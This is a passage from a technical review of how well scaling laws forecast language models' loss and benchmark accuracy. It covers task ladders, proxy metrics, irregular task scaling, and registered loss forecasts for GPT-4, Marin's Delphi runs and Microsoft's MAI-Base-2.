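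*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version. It used a scaling ladder of 16 models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to forecast the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two large models. The standard method forecast accuracy in two steps, using only the loss on the right answer. The alternative replaced this loss with the negative logarithm of the right answer's share, adjusted for the length of each choice. The table gives the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model in percentage points of accuracy.

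| Benchmark | Questions | Error using the right answer only | Error using all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 5.1 |

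Including the wrong choices helped on four of the smaller benchmarks but made the forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag much worse. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model were similar.

The wrong choices did contain useful information. When Bhagia and colleagues used the large models' actual values instead of predicted ones, the right answer's share of the probability across all choices gave better estimates of accuracy than the loss on the right answer, with an average relative error of 2.75% against 3.6%. But they could not predict this share precisely enough. On PIQA, which has two choices per question, guessing gives a value of 0.69 on their length-adjusted measure of the share, while 0.65 already corresponds to an accuracy of 83%. A small error in predicting this value therefore causes a large error in the predicted accuracy.

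Bhagia and colleagues tested the remedy only partially, because they fitted one average per benchmark instead of a trend for each choice. Still, their standard method predicted MMLU accuracy to within 0.6 points without information about the wrong choices. Modelling them is evidently not always necessary, at least when researchers score models on the text of the answers, as they did here, rather than on the letter.

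In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit every choice separately, using 189 models and 31,554 questions. They started from a formula that psychologists use for human tests, in which the probability of choosing option k is proportional to exp(aₖθ + cₖ), where θ is the model's ability, cₖ is the option's general appeal, and aₖ sets how that appeal changes with ability. As ability rises from low to moderate, more models can pick a wrong choice with a middling aₖ, then switch to the right answer as ability rises further. Fei and colleagues added terms for habits such as preferring a particular letter.

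Fei and colleagues then predicted answers that they had left out of the fit. Their method identified the option a model would choose 70.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best method that used only whether answers were right or wrong. The gain was much smaller when predicting whether an answer would be correct (84.0% against 82.3%). So wrong choices follow regular patterns, but knowing them added little to forecasts of accuracy. The predicted answers also came from a known group of models. To forecast a larger model, the researchers would first have to predict its ability from its compute.

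Wu and Lo tried to forecast the accuracy of stronger models using only models from before the rise in scores. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. This method predicted the rise on MMLU better than an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy. But they had located the start of the rise by eye and chosen the form of each curve to suit patterns they had already seen. They were also lucky that the errors offset each other in the average, since the curve for easy questions tended to be too high and the curve for hard questions too low.

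### Proxy metrics

Another approach is to replace accuracy with a proxy metric that scales more regularly. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared several proxies for choosing training text. They trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on each of 25 collections of text. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one with the better small-model score also led to higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters.

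At most small sizes, the probability of the right answer predicted the ranking of the collections at least as well as any other metric. So did the total probability of all the choices, perhaps because it shows whether a model has seen text on the subject. Metrics that penalise probability on wrong choices, such as the right answer's share of that total, behaved much like accuracy. On some benchmarks they became the better guide, but only in the last tenfold increase in compute before the target. This suggests that wrong choices matter most for short-range forecasts, when the small models are already nearly as good as the target. However, Magnusson and colleagues tested only the ranking of the collections, which is easier to predict than a score.

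How a model ranks right tokens against wrong ones can follow a regular law. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) measured how often the correct token ranks among a model's top predictions, and found that this happens predictably more often as model size increases in four model families. But this measure ranks the correct token against the whole vocabulary, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, written to be tempting.

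*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) applies ranks of this kind to worked solutions. A person or a stronger model writes a solution, and the researchers record what the tested model predicts at each token. They calculate ten quantities, including the rank of the expert's next token and the gap between its probability and that of the most probable token. They combine these with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics. A weak model can score well on some of them before it can solve the problem.

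To test the proxies, they used saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from the first 80,000 training steps. For each benchmark, they chose one proxy, fitted a curve relating it to accuracy, and applied the curve to the final model at 1.4 million steps. They did the same with loss on general web text and with compute. The table shows five of the ten benchmarks, with errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss on web text | Compute |
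|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxies more than halved the average error, but they were the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues call their results on the other five comparable, which is hard to accept for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. The best proxy also differs from task to task. All the extrapolations come from one 7-billion-parameter model and its post-trained version, so they don't show that the method can use small models to predict the results of large ones. A complete forecast would also have to predict the proxy's future value. Patel and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on harder benchmarks, extrapolating to about four times the training, with an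 average error of 3% of the proxy's range. They did not compare their proxies with the loss on the right answer, which Bhagia and colleagues had used to predict MMLU accuracy to within a point.

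## How many of 46 benchmark tasks follow a scaling law

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) found in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* that a language model's average score over many tasks can be closely predicted from its loss. Lourie and colleagues studied the same test results from the same models one task at a time, and found a regular curve on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). The two findings are compatible because an average can be regular even when most of its parts are not. The first supports forecasts about general performance, and the second supports forecasts about particular abilities.

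### From loss to average error

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public text collections, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Many of the models were overtrained, meaning they processed far more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of a compute budget. Developers often overtrain on purpose because a small model is cheaper to run after training.

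Their forecast has two steps. The first predicts the loss from the training compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η) · C^−η

E is the irreducible loss, and a, b and η are constants to fit. The exponent η doesn't depend on M, so overtraining shifts the curve without changing how quickly the loss above the floor falls. The second step converts the loss into the average share of wrong answers:

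Err = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ determine how the error falls as the loss decreases. In terms of perplexity, the formula is ε − k / perplexity^γ.

For the models trained on RedPajama, the second formula is 0.857 − 2.21·exp(−0.715L). The largest of these models has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens. With the published constants, the first formula predicts a loss of about 2.46 on C4 text for this model, and the second converts that loss into an average error of about 48% over 17 tasks. Random guessing would give an error of about 81%. The forecast differed from the measured error by 0.05% of the measured value, although the models used to make it had used about a twentieth of the large model's compute.

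An error as small as 0.05% is partly luck. The same method was off by 0.14% for the largest model trained on C4, by 2.94% for the one trained on RefinedWeb, and by 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama. The second step also uses only six models. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of these, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The loss was easier to predict. Five small models, which took less than a tenth of the compute of the six, were enough to predict it to within 0.7%.

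Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. The table gives their errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, again as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

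If a model gets 35% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% is off by 28 percentage points. The single-task forecasts also depended heavily on which models were included in the fit. For the C4 models, leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model cut the relative error on ARC Easy from 29% to 0.9% but raised it on OpenBookQA from 17% to 96%.

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks by keeping only those on which at least one of their models with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. This rule excludes tasks that only larger models can do, which are the hardest to forecast. To check its effect, they also predicted the average over all 46 tasks, and were accurate to within 3%. This check is limited because the models stay near chance throughout on some of the added tasks, and scores that don't change are easy to predict. If scores on the other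 29 tasks didn't change at all, a 3-point error in the average of the 17 would shrink to 1.1 points in the average of the 46.

### Sorting the 46 tasks

Lourie and colleagues plotted each task's score against the loss. They called a task predictable if its score followed a curve of the same shape as the one Gadre and colleagues had fitted to the average, so that the points fall close to a straight line once the loss is transformed. They found 18 of the 46 tasks predictable and divided the other 28 among five categories.

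| Category | Score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | Improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | Shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then rises steeply along an S-shaped curve |

The paper gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so someone else sorting the same plots might put a few tasks in different categories. This matters less than how to interpret a task's exclusion from the 18.

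Some of the irregularity comes from the tests. Fifteen of the 46 tasks have fewer than 300 questions, and two have only 32. The score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points on a 32-question test, compared with 0.5 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. Lourie and colleagues also found that one version of the testing software had the wrong answer key for Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations. Gadre and colleagues used that version for at least some of their experiments. Lourie and colleagues say they left the task out of their analyses for this reason, although their total of 46 still seems to include it.

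Whether a trend appears also depends on the range of models tested. Every run by Gadre and colleagues used less than 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that MMLU scores start to rise only at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in models without special practice on multiple-choice questions. A lack of trend below that point is therefore little evidence about larger models. Scores on breakthrough tasks do follow a curve, but not the one Lourie and colleagues were testing. A forecaster can fit an S-shaped curve to results from both sides of the rise, but can't tell from the flat part alone where the rise will come. For most practical purposes, the category therefore belongs among the failures.

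For these reasons, 39% probably underestimates how many tasks have some regular relation to scale, though it may overestimate how many can be forecast. Gadre and colleagues give ARC Easy as an example of a task whose error follows their curve, yet their forecasts for it were off by 5% to 29%.

Inverse scaling is the most awkward category to forecast, because every standard scaling law assumes that scores only rise with scale. It can arise when a model learns to find a wrong answer plausible before it learns why the answer is wrong. This seems to have happened with Wu and Lo's question about where heat "doesn't flow", on which mid-sized models preferred the answer that ignores the negation. With enough scale the trend may reverse, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling. The two patterns can't be distinguished using small models alone. If four models of increasing size score 40%, 36%,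 33% and 31%, a fifth, larger model might score 30% or 45%. The models in the 46-task data stop at 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the tasks in the inverse category could prove to be U-shaped if larger models were tested.

### Changing the validation text or the test set-up

Researchers who compare models trained on different collections need to measure the loss on a common text, called the validation text, because each model's training loss is measured on different material. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, first with C4 as the validation text and then with a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

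On HellaSwag, the C4 and RedPajama models fall on one curve when C4 is the validation text. When the validation text is code, the C4 models appear to score much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models do better at a given loss on C4 text, but the C4 models do better when the loss is measured on code.

The models and their scores are the same in all these plots, and the reversal likely occurs because C4 contains very little code. For example, a C4 model and a RedPajama model might have equal HellaSwag scores and the same loss of 2.6 on C4 text, but losses of 2.0 and 1.2 on code. In a plot against the loss on code, the C4 model would look like the better learner because it reaches the same score at a much higher loss, when it has only seen less code. A comparison at equal compute would avoid this problem. But forecasters often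 use loss because it lets them compare models of different sizes and training lengths, and the reversal shows that this works only when the models learned from similar text.

Lourie and colleagues then tested whether a task stays in the same category when someone else runs the experiment. Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, a study by Magnusson and colleagues that compared collections of training text. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4 for 200 saved versions of the DataDecide models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and plotted both sets of results on the same axes. Three of the ten tasks behaved differently in the two sets.

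| Task | Models of Gadre and colleagues | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | Clean scaling law |
| BoolQ | Visible trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Positive trend | Positive trend with a very different shape and amount of noise |

At least part of this is easy to explain. The BoolQ trend is missing from DataDecide because its models cover too narrow a range of losses to show it. For CommonsenseQA, the two studies gave different tests, since the software of Gadre and colleagues offers fewer answer options. The two programs also differ in prompt wording, the number of worked examples, and whether a model answers with a letter or is scored on the text of the answer. Earlier experiments on MMLU showed that this last choice alone can create or remove a jump. A scaling law for CommonsenseQA therefore applies to one version of the test, and a forecaster who takes the law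 from a published paper has to use the paper's whole protocol.

### Regular averages with irregular parts

The following invented scores, in per cent, show how an average can rise steadily when only one of its four tasks does.

| Task | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30 | 38 | 46 | 54 |
| Breakthrough | 0 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Nonmonotonic | 41 | 55 | 64 | 39 |
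| Trendless | 25 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Average | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |

Extrapolating from the first three models gives the correct average for the fourth, 42. The same method would probably give about 15 on the breakthrough task, where the fourth model scores 50, and about 70 on the nonmonotonic task, where it scores 39. The average is still correct because the first estimate is too low, the second is too high, and the errors cancel.

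Forecast errors on individual tasks cancel in an average only by luck when there are few tasks, but with many tasks they are likely to largely cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks are each off by about 10 points and the errors are unrelated, the forecast of their average is off by about 10/√17, or 2.4 points. Averaging also smooths out sudden rises. A jump from 0 to 50% on one of the 17 tasks raises the average by only about 3 points, and a series of such jumps at different model sizes looks like a gentle slope.

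The errors don't cancel when they have a common cause. If several tasks in an average require a letter as the answer, and models learn to answer with letters at about the same size, scores on those tasks will jump together, and so will the average. Results from Gadre and colleagues hint at how much the forecast depends on the mix of tasks. As they raised the threshold for including a task, the forecast error stayed below 10% until they kept only tasks on which a small model was at least 40 points above chance. The error then rose sharply, with only a few tasks left to average.

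A predictable average is more useful for some decisions than for others. Gadre and colleagues ranked nine of their larger models by predicted average error and got a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, which is good enough to help a developer choose between training recipes. The average is of little help to a safety team that wants to know whether the next model will be able to plan a cyberattack. That ability is only one task among many, and the average would look the same whether performance on it was steady or about to jump.

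### Task ladders

Bhagia and colleagues took up the harder problem of forecasting individual tasks, with the 16 small models and the two large OLMo 2 models described above. Their two steps go through a loss that is specific to each task:

1. For each benchmark, they measure the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte, and fit the Chinchilla formula to it. This step uses the 16 finished models.
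2. They fit an S-shaped curve that turns this task loss into accuracy: a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b. This step uses about 1,400 saved versions of the small models, plus one artificial point that ties a loss of zero to an accuracy of 100%.
3. They insert the large model's N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

The artificial point keeps the curve sensible on tasks where the small models have barely begun to improve. The table shows the forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 200 times as much compute to train as the largest of the small models.

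| Benchmark | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The forecasts for the two large models were off by an average of 1.1 points on the four tasks at the top of the table and 6.9 points on the other four. Bhagia and colleagues found that scores on the second group also tend to vary more between neighbouring saved versions of the same model, so part of the error comes from that variation.

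The two ARC forecasts also failed because the first step predicted too high a loss and the second gave too low an accuracy for any given loss. Given the 7-billion-parameter model's true loss on ARC Challenge, the second step would have underestimated its accuracy by 7.6%. The two steps together underestimated it by 16.9%. Neither problem was visible in the small models, which both formulas fitted to within 3% on every task.

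These are good results over a long extrapolation compared with the single-task errors of Gadre and colleagues. The choice of tasks helped somewhat, because Bhagia and colleagues dropped two of the ten benchmarks in their original suite, BoolQ and WinoGrande (a set of puzzles about what a word refers to), on which the small models' scores didn't rise steadily. If those two count as failures, the method came within about two points on four tasks out of ten. This is close to the 39% of Lourie and colleagues, though the two numbers measure different things. The small models scored above chance on the remaining tasks partly because Bhagia and colleagues scored the text of the answers rather than the letter. They note that models can't answer with a letter until they have several billion parameters, and the largest of their small models had 1.3 billion.

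### A direct law for accuracy

If errors in the first step grow in the second, it may be better to have only one step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a law that goes straight from compute to accuracy:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers, who work at Apple, first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The law has the same form as the formula that explained GPT-3's arithmetic, −ln(accuracy) = L·(c/N)^α, with compute in place of parameters. They chose this form because it fits the data, and they give no reason why it should hold.

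The next table works through an invented case with four answer options, in which ten times the compute halves −ln(Q).

| Compute (FLOP) | −ln(Q) | Rescaled accuracy, Q | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 6.44 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 10²⁰ | 3.22 | 4% | 28% |
| 10²¹ | 1.61 | 20% | 40% |
| 10²² | 0.80 | 45% | 59% |
| 10²³ | 0.40 | 67% | 75% |

The left-hand quantity falls by the same factor at every step, while accuracy follows an S-curve that starts nearly flat. Two models on the flat part are in principle enough to determine the whole curve, but the difference between 25% and 28% is easily lost in noise. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so they would have discarded the first two rows of the example.

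They tested the law on twelve benchmarks, including school science questions, trivia, grade-school maths and short programs. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 2.0 percentage points in one comparison and 1.5 in another. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the maths benchmark GSM8K, and the smallest was 0.5 points, on the science questions of SciQ. Two-step forecasts on the same models were off by 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve used for the second step.

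Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU and HellaSwag, where their two-step forecast beat a single-step one. This could be because Krajewski and colleagues used 20 training tokens per parameter throughout their comparison, so compute alone determined both model size and training length. The ladder included models trained at up to ten times that ratio, and its targets were overtrained much further. When the ratio varies, two models can use the same compute and end with different losses, but a formula that contains only compute predicts the same score for both. Krajewski and colleagues have a second version of their law for this case, −ln(Q) = A/N^α + B/D^β. Its average error was 1.8 points on larger or more heavily overtrained models, but they did not compare it with a two-step forecast.

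It is unclear how far this result answers Lourie and colleagues. As far as the paper indicates, Krajewski and colleagues did not pick their twelve benchmarks by how well they scaled, and they predicted WinoGrande, which Bhagia and colleagues had set aside as irregular, to within 1.2 points. But their list leaves out MMLU, BoolQ and CommonsenseQA, the three tasks whose behaviour changed between studies. They also extrapolated by only 6.7 times, compared with 200 for the ladder. And their models could score above chance on maths and programming because a quarter of the training text was maths and code. When they trained a second series on C4 alone, those scores stayed at chance, and they fitted the law only to the eight benchmarks on which the models had scored more than 10 points above chance. They say that extrapolation is reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs from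 task to task.

### A predictor trained on other models' scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho gave up on formulas because of their own finding. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026), they and two colleagues instead trained a neural network to learn from past training runs how scores tend to change. They used 144 runs from DataDecide, covering six model sizes between 90 million and 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of text, with scores on 66 tasks. The network receives a model's accuracy on a task at several points in its training and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts the model's accuracy at a later point.

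In the tests, the network was given the first 20% of a run and predicted the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss. The curve had an advantage because it was given the true later loss, which a forecaster would have to predict. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and on 13 tasks held out of training. The ranges it gave with its forecasts were meant to contain 80% of the results and contained 77.6%.

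About 90% of the improvement came from using the earlier scores flexibly, and only about 10% from the individual token probabilities. A version given the average probability instead did no better than one given no information about the text. This supports the argument of Lourie and colleagues that an average loss hides much of what matters for a task. More importantly, a task's own past scores are the best guide to its future scores.

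This is the only reply that kept a whole suite of tasks without removing the irregular ones, but its 66 tasks are less varied than the number suggests. They appear to be nine benchmarks plus the 57 subjects of MMLU, counted separately. Small models improve little on MMLU, so their scores are easy to predict roughly. Always predicting each subject's average from past runs gives an error of 3.9 points on MMLU, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curve and 2.0 for the network. On BoolQ, where Bhagia and colleagues had seen no steady improvement, the errors are 7.0, 6.5 and 5.3, so even the network does not make that task predictable.

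The network also solves a different problem from the ladder, because it can't make the kind of forecast reported here until a developer has completed a fifth of the large model's training run. The forecast is useful for deciding whether to continue a run, and the network picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

### Equal loss on the same training data

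All these methods fix the training data or, in the case of the network, learn from many runs on different data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated why this matters. They studied loss-to-loss laws, which relate a model's loss on one text to its loss on another. In their case the first is general text and the second consists of the correct answers to benchmark questions:

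task loss = K · (text loss − Eₓ)^κ + Eᵧ

Eₓ and Eᵧ are the floors for the two losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. As a model trains, its saved versions trace such a curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one aspect of training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. They used more than 6,000 saved versions and answers from nine benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and both parts of ARC.

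Changing the training data moved the curve a long way. Changing the tokenizer moved it a little, and model size, context length and training settings had hardly any effect. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, which reads text through a running memory instead of attention, made only a slight difference. So two models that learned from the same data and have the same loss on general text should have about the same loss on the benchmark answers, however they were built. Some models published by another group were the one exception. They lay clearly off the curve, possibly because they use the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict them.

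This agrees with what Du and colleagues found for their models of three sizes. It also explains why the comparison between C4 and RedPajama could reverse. Those models had learned from different data, so each group had its own curve for every pair of texts, and no validation text was neutral between them. A developer who tests a new architecture on the same data can reuse the relationship between text loss and task loss, but has to measure it again after changing the data. An outsider who doesn't know what data a company trained on can't use it.

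Accuracy may not follow a regular trend even when task loss does. On ARC Challenge, Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba model never did better than guessing, yet its task loss followed the curve as well as on any other benchmark. The law therefore doesn't conflict with Lourie and colleagues' finding that accuracy often scales irregularly.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in their 2024 essay *AI Scaling Myths* that scaling laws describe perplexity, which hardly matters to users, and don't show which abilities a larger model will have. This objection is too broad, because loss on ordinary text does predict loss on benchmark answers, average scores and, for a developer with a well-built ladder of smaller models, scores on some individual tasks. The objection is stronger for abilities that no existing model has, which are the ones a forecaster would most like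 to predict. Gadre and colleagues selected tasks that small models could already do to some extent, Bhagia and colleagues dropped tasks without a steady rise, and Krajewski and colleagues discarded runs close to chance, so such an ability would have failed all three criteria.

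## Forecasts of large training runs: GPT-4, Delphi and MAI-Base-2

A scaling law is most useful before an expensive training run, when nobody can yet measure the model it describes. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are the best-known example, but outsiders could check very little about them. In 2026 the open project Marin registered a forecast before training the largest of its Delphi models, and researchers at Meta later calculated how accurate a forecast for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 would have been. Loss forecasts were accurate in all three cases. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast, because the small models used to make the forecast often fail the benchmark almost completely.

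### GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. To predict the loss, OpenAI fitted a power law in compute with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's final loss, measured on OpenAI's internal codebase, was close to the predicted value.

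OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a computer grades by running the model's code. The law was:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. This law has the same shape as the one Krajewski and colleagues later used for accuracy, but it takes the logarithm for each problem before averaging, which gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and another in one attempt out of 200, its average pass rate is about 25%, but the left side of the formula is 3.0, the same as for a model that solves both problems 5% of the time. If a small model never solves a problem, the left side is infinite and the law can't be applied.

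OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the others into six groups by how difficult they were for small models. Before training ended, it registered predictions based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It plotted results for only one group, 23 problems that make up 14% of the benchmark, and the forecast for that group was very accurate. OpenAI said that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It made no forecast for the problems that small models can't solve, which matter most to someone watching for new abilities.

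OpenAI also gave an example of a result that researchers would not have predicted from small models. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Outsiders could not check most of this, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or compute, and it published the predictions only together with the results. It has since released somewhat more about the loss of its models. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that leading developers all report their loss on a common test and agree on limits that they would not cross until safety monitoring catches up. On OpenAI's test, GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91 and the company's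 newest models are below 0.8. Developers could apply such a limit before a run starts only if they can reliably forecast the run's loss.

### Delphi

Delphi is a scaling ladder with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens. Marin forecast its final loss as follows:

1. At each of the smaller budgets, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, it trained models of several sizes, as in the second Chinchilla method.
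2. It fitted a scaling law to these models.
3. It registered the law's prediction for a run with 10²³ FLOP, about 300 times the largest budget in the fit.
4. It trained the large model and compared the losses.

The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

Some of the small runs are useful because they show how much loss rises when a model is too large for its compute budget. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter instead of the usual 20 or so.

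Marin put much of its effort into the training recipe. Earlier laws had gone wrong partly because the same settings suited some model sizes better than others, so Delphi's recipe calculates the settings for each run by fixed rules. The learning rate rises over the first 10% of every run and falls to zero over the last 20%. The recipe also lowers the learning rate for longer runs, multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. In the largest run this factor is about 0.19. A modified training procedure keeps the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value, which removes the need to tune weight decay.

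Loss changes slowly, so even a crude forecast can have a small percentage error. Delphi's error of 0.2% is also small compared with the improvement that Marin was trying to predict. With the revised Chinchilla constants, the loss would fall from about 2.42 nats at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to 2.03 at 10²³, and an error of 0.2% would be 0.004 nats, or about 1% of that fall. Delphi's figures will differ because it uses different text and a different recipe, but the error would still be a small part of the improvement. It is also smaller than the 0.02 nats by which Kaplan and colleagues expected two runs to differ because of the random seed. Unless large runs vary much less than that, some of the accuracy was luck, and there was only one run at 10²³ FLOP to test the forecast.

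The result is still better evidence than OpenAI's because Marin released its models, the data behind its plots and the means to reproduce its training text, so other researchers can fit their own curves to the same runs. However, the forecast applies only to models that split their compute between model size and training data in a roughly optimal way, not to overtrained ones.

### Several forecasts from one ladder

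A different curve fitted to the same small models might have given a worse forecast. Delphi was one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits of the Chinchilla formula can imply very different compute budgets. Starting the fitting procedure from more points doesn't always help either. On the Llama 3 ladder, the standard procedure found a better fit from 32 starting combinations of constants than from 3,125, because the larger set did not include the smaller one.

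An accurate forecast is therefore evidence for the training recipe, formula and fitting method together. If a forecast is bad, the losses may still follow a scaling law, because a different fit to the same models might have been accurate.

A later Marin run, called the Hero Run, allows a comparison of two forecasts from the same small models. The run is training a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some parts of its network, called experts, so 23 billion of its roughly 535 billion parameters are active for each token. Marin extrapolated a scaling law from four smaller runs. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, used the same four runs plus five measurements from the first 3.84% of the large one, and froze their forecast on 25 August 2026. They used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, instead of a formula. TabPFN takes a table of past training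 runs and predicts the missing results without further training.

By 24 September, the Hero Run had produced 14 more measurements and was 14.61% complete.

| Forecast | Information used | Average error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's scaling law | Four smaller runs | 0.058 |
| TabPFN | Four smaller runs | 0.079 |
| TabPFN | Four smaller runs and the start of the large run | 0.022 |

With the same information, Marin's formula did better than the neural network. Li and Liu's advantage came from the early measurements, so their method is better suited to updating a forecast during a run than to deciding whether to start one. They found a similar benefit on seven of the larger Delphi runs, where adding the first 20% of each run cut the average error on the rest by 56%. TabPFN also gave a range meant to contain 90% of the Hero Run's measurements, and all 14 fell inside it. But all 14 came from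 the early part of the run, so they don't test the forecast of its final loss.

Marin had registered a forecast for another mixture-of-experts model earlier in 2026. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The finished model reportedly had a lower loss. Although this is good for the developer, it is still a forecasting error and matters as much as an equally large error in the other direction.

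### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 is also a mixture-of-experts model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. Training it on 50 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which is 240 times the compute of the largest Delphi model. The run took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

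Microsoft AI (2026) described the training in October 2026. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, give the company's law for the final loss:

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 (C/10²²)^−0.177

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.428 | 1.124 |
| 10²³ | 0.285 | 0.981 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.189 | 0.885 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.126 | 0.822 |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ (MAI-Base-2) | 0.108 | 0.804 |

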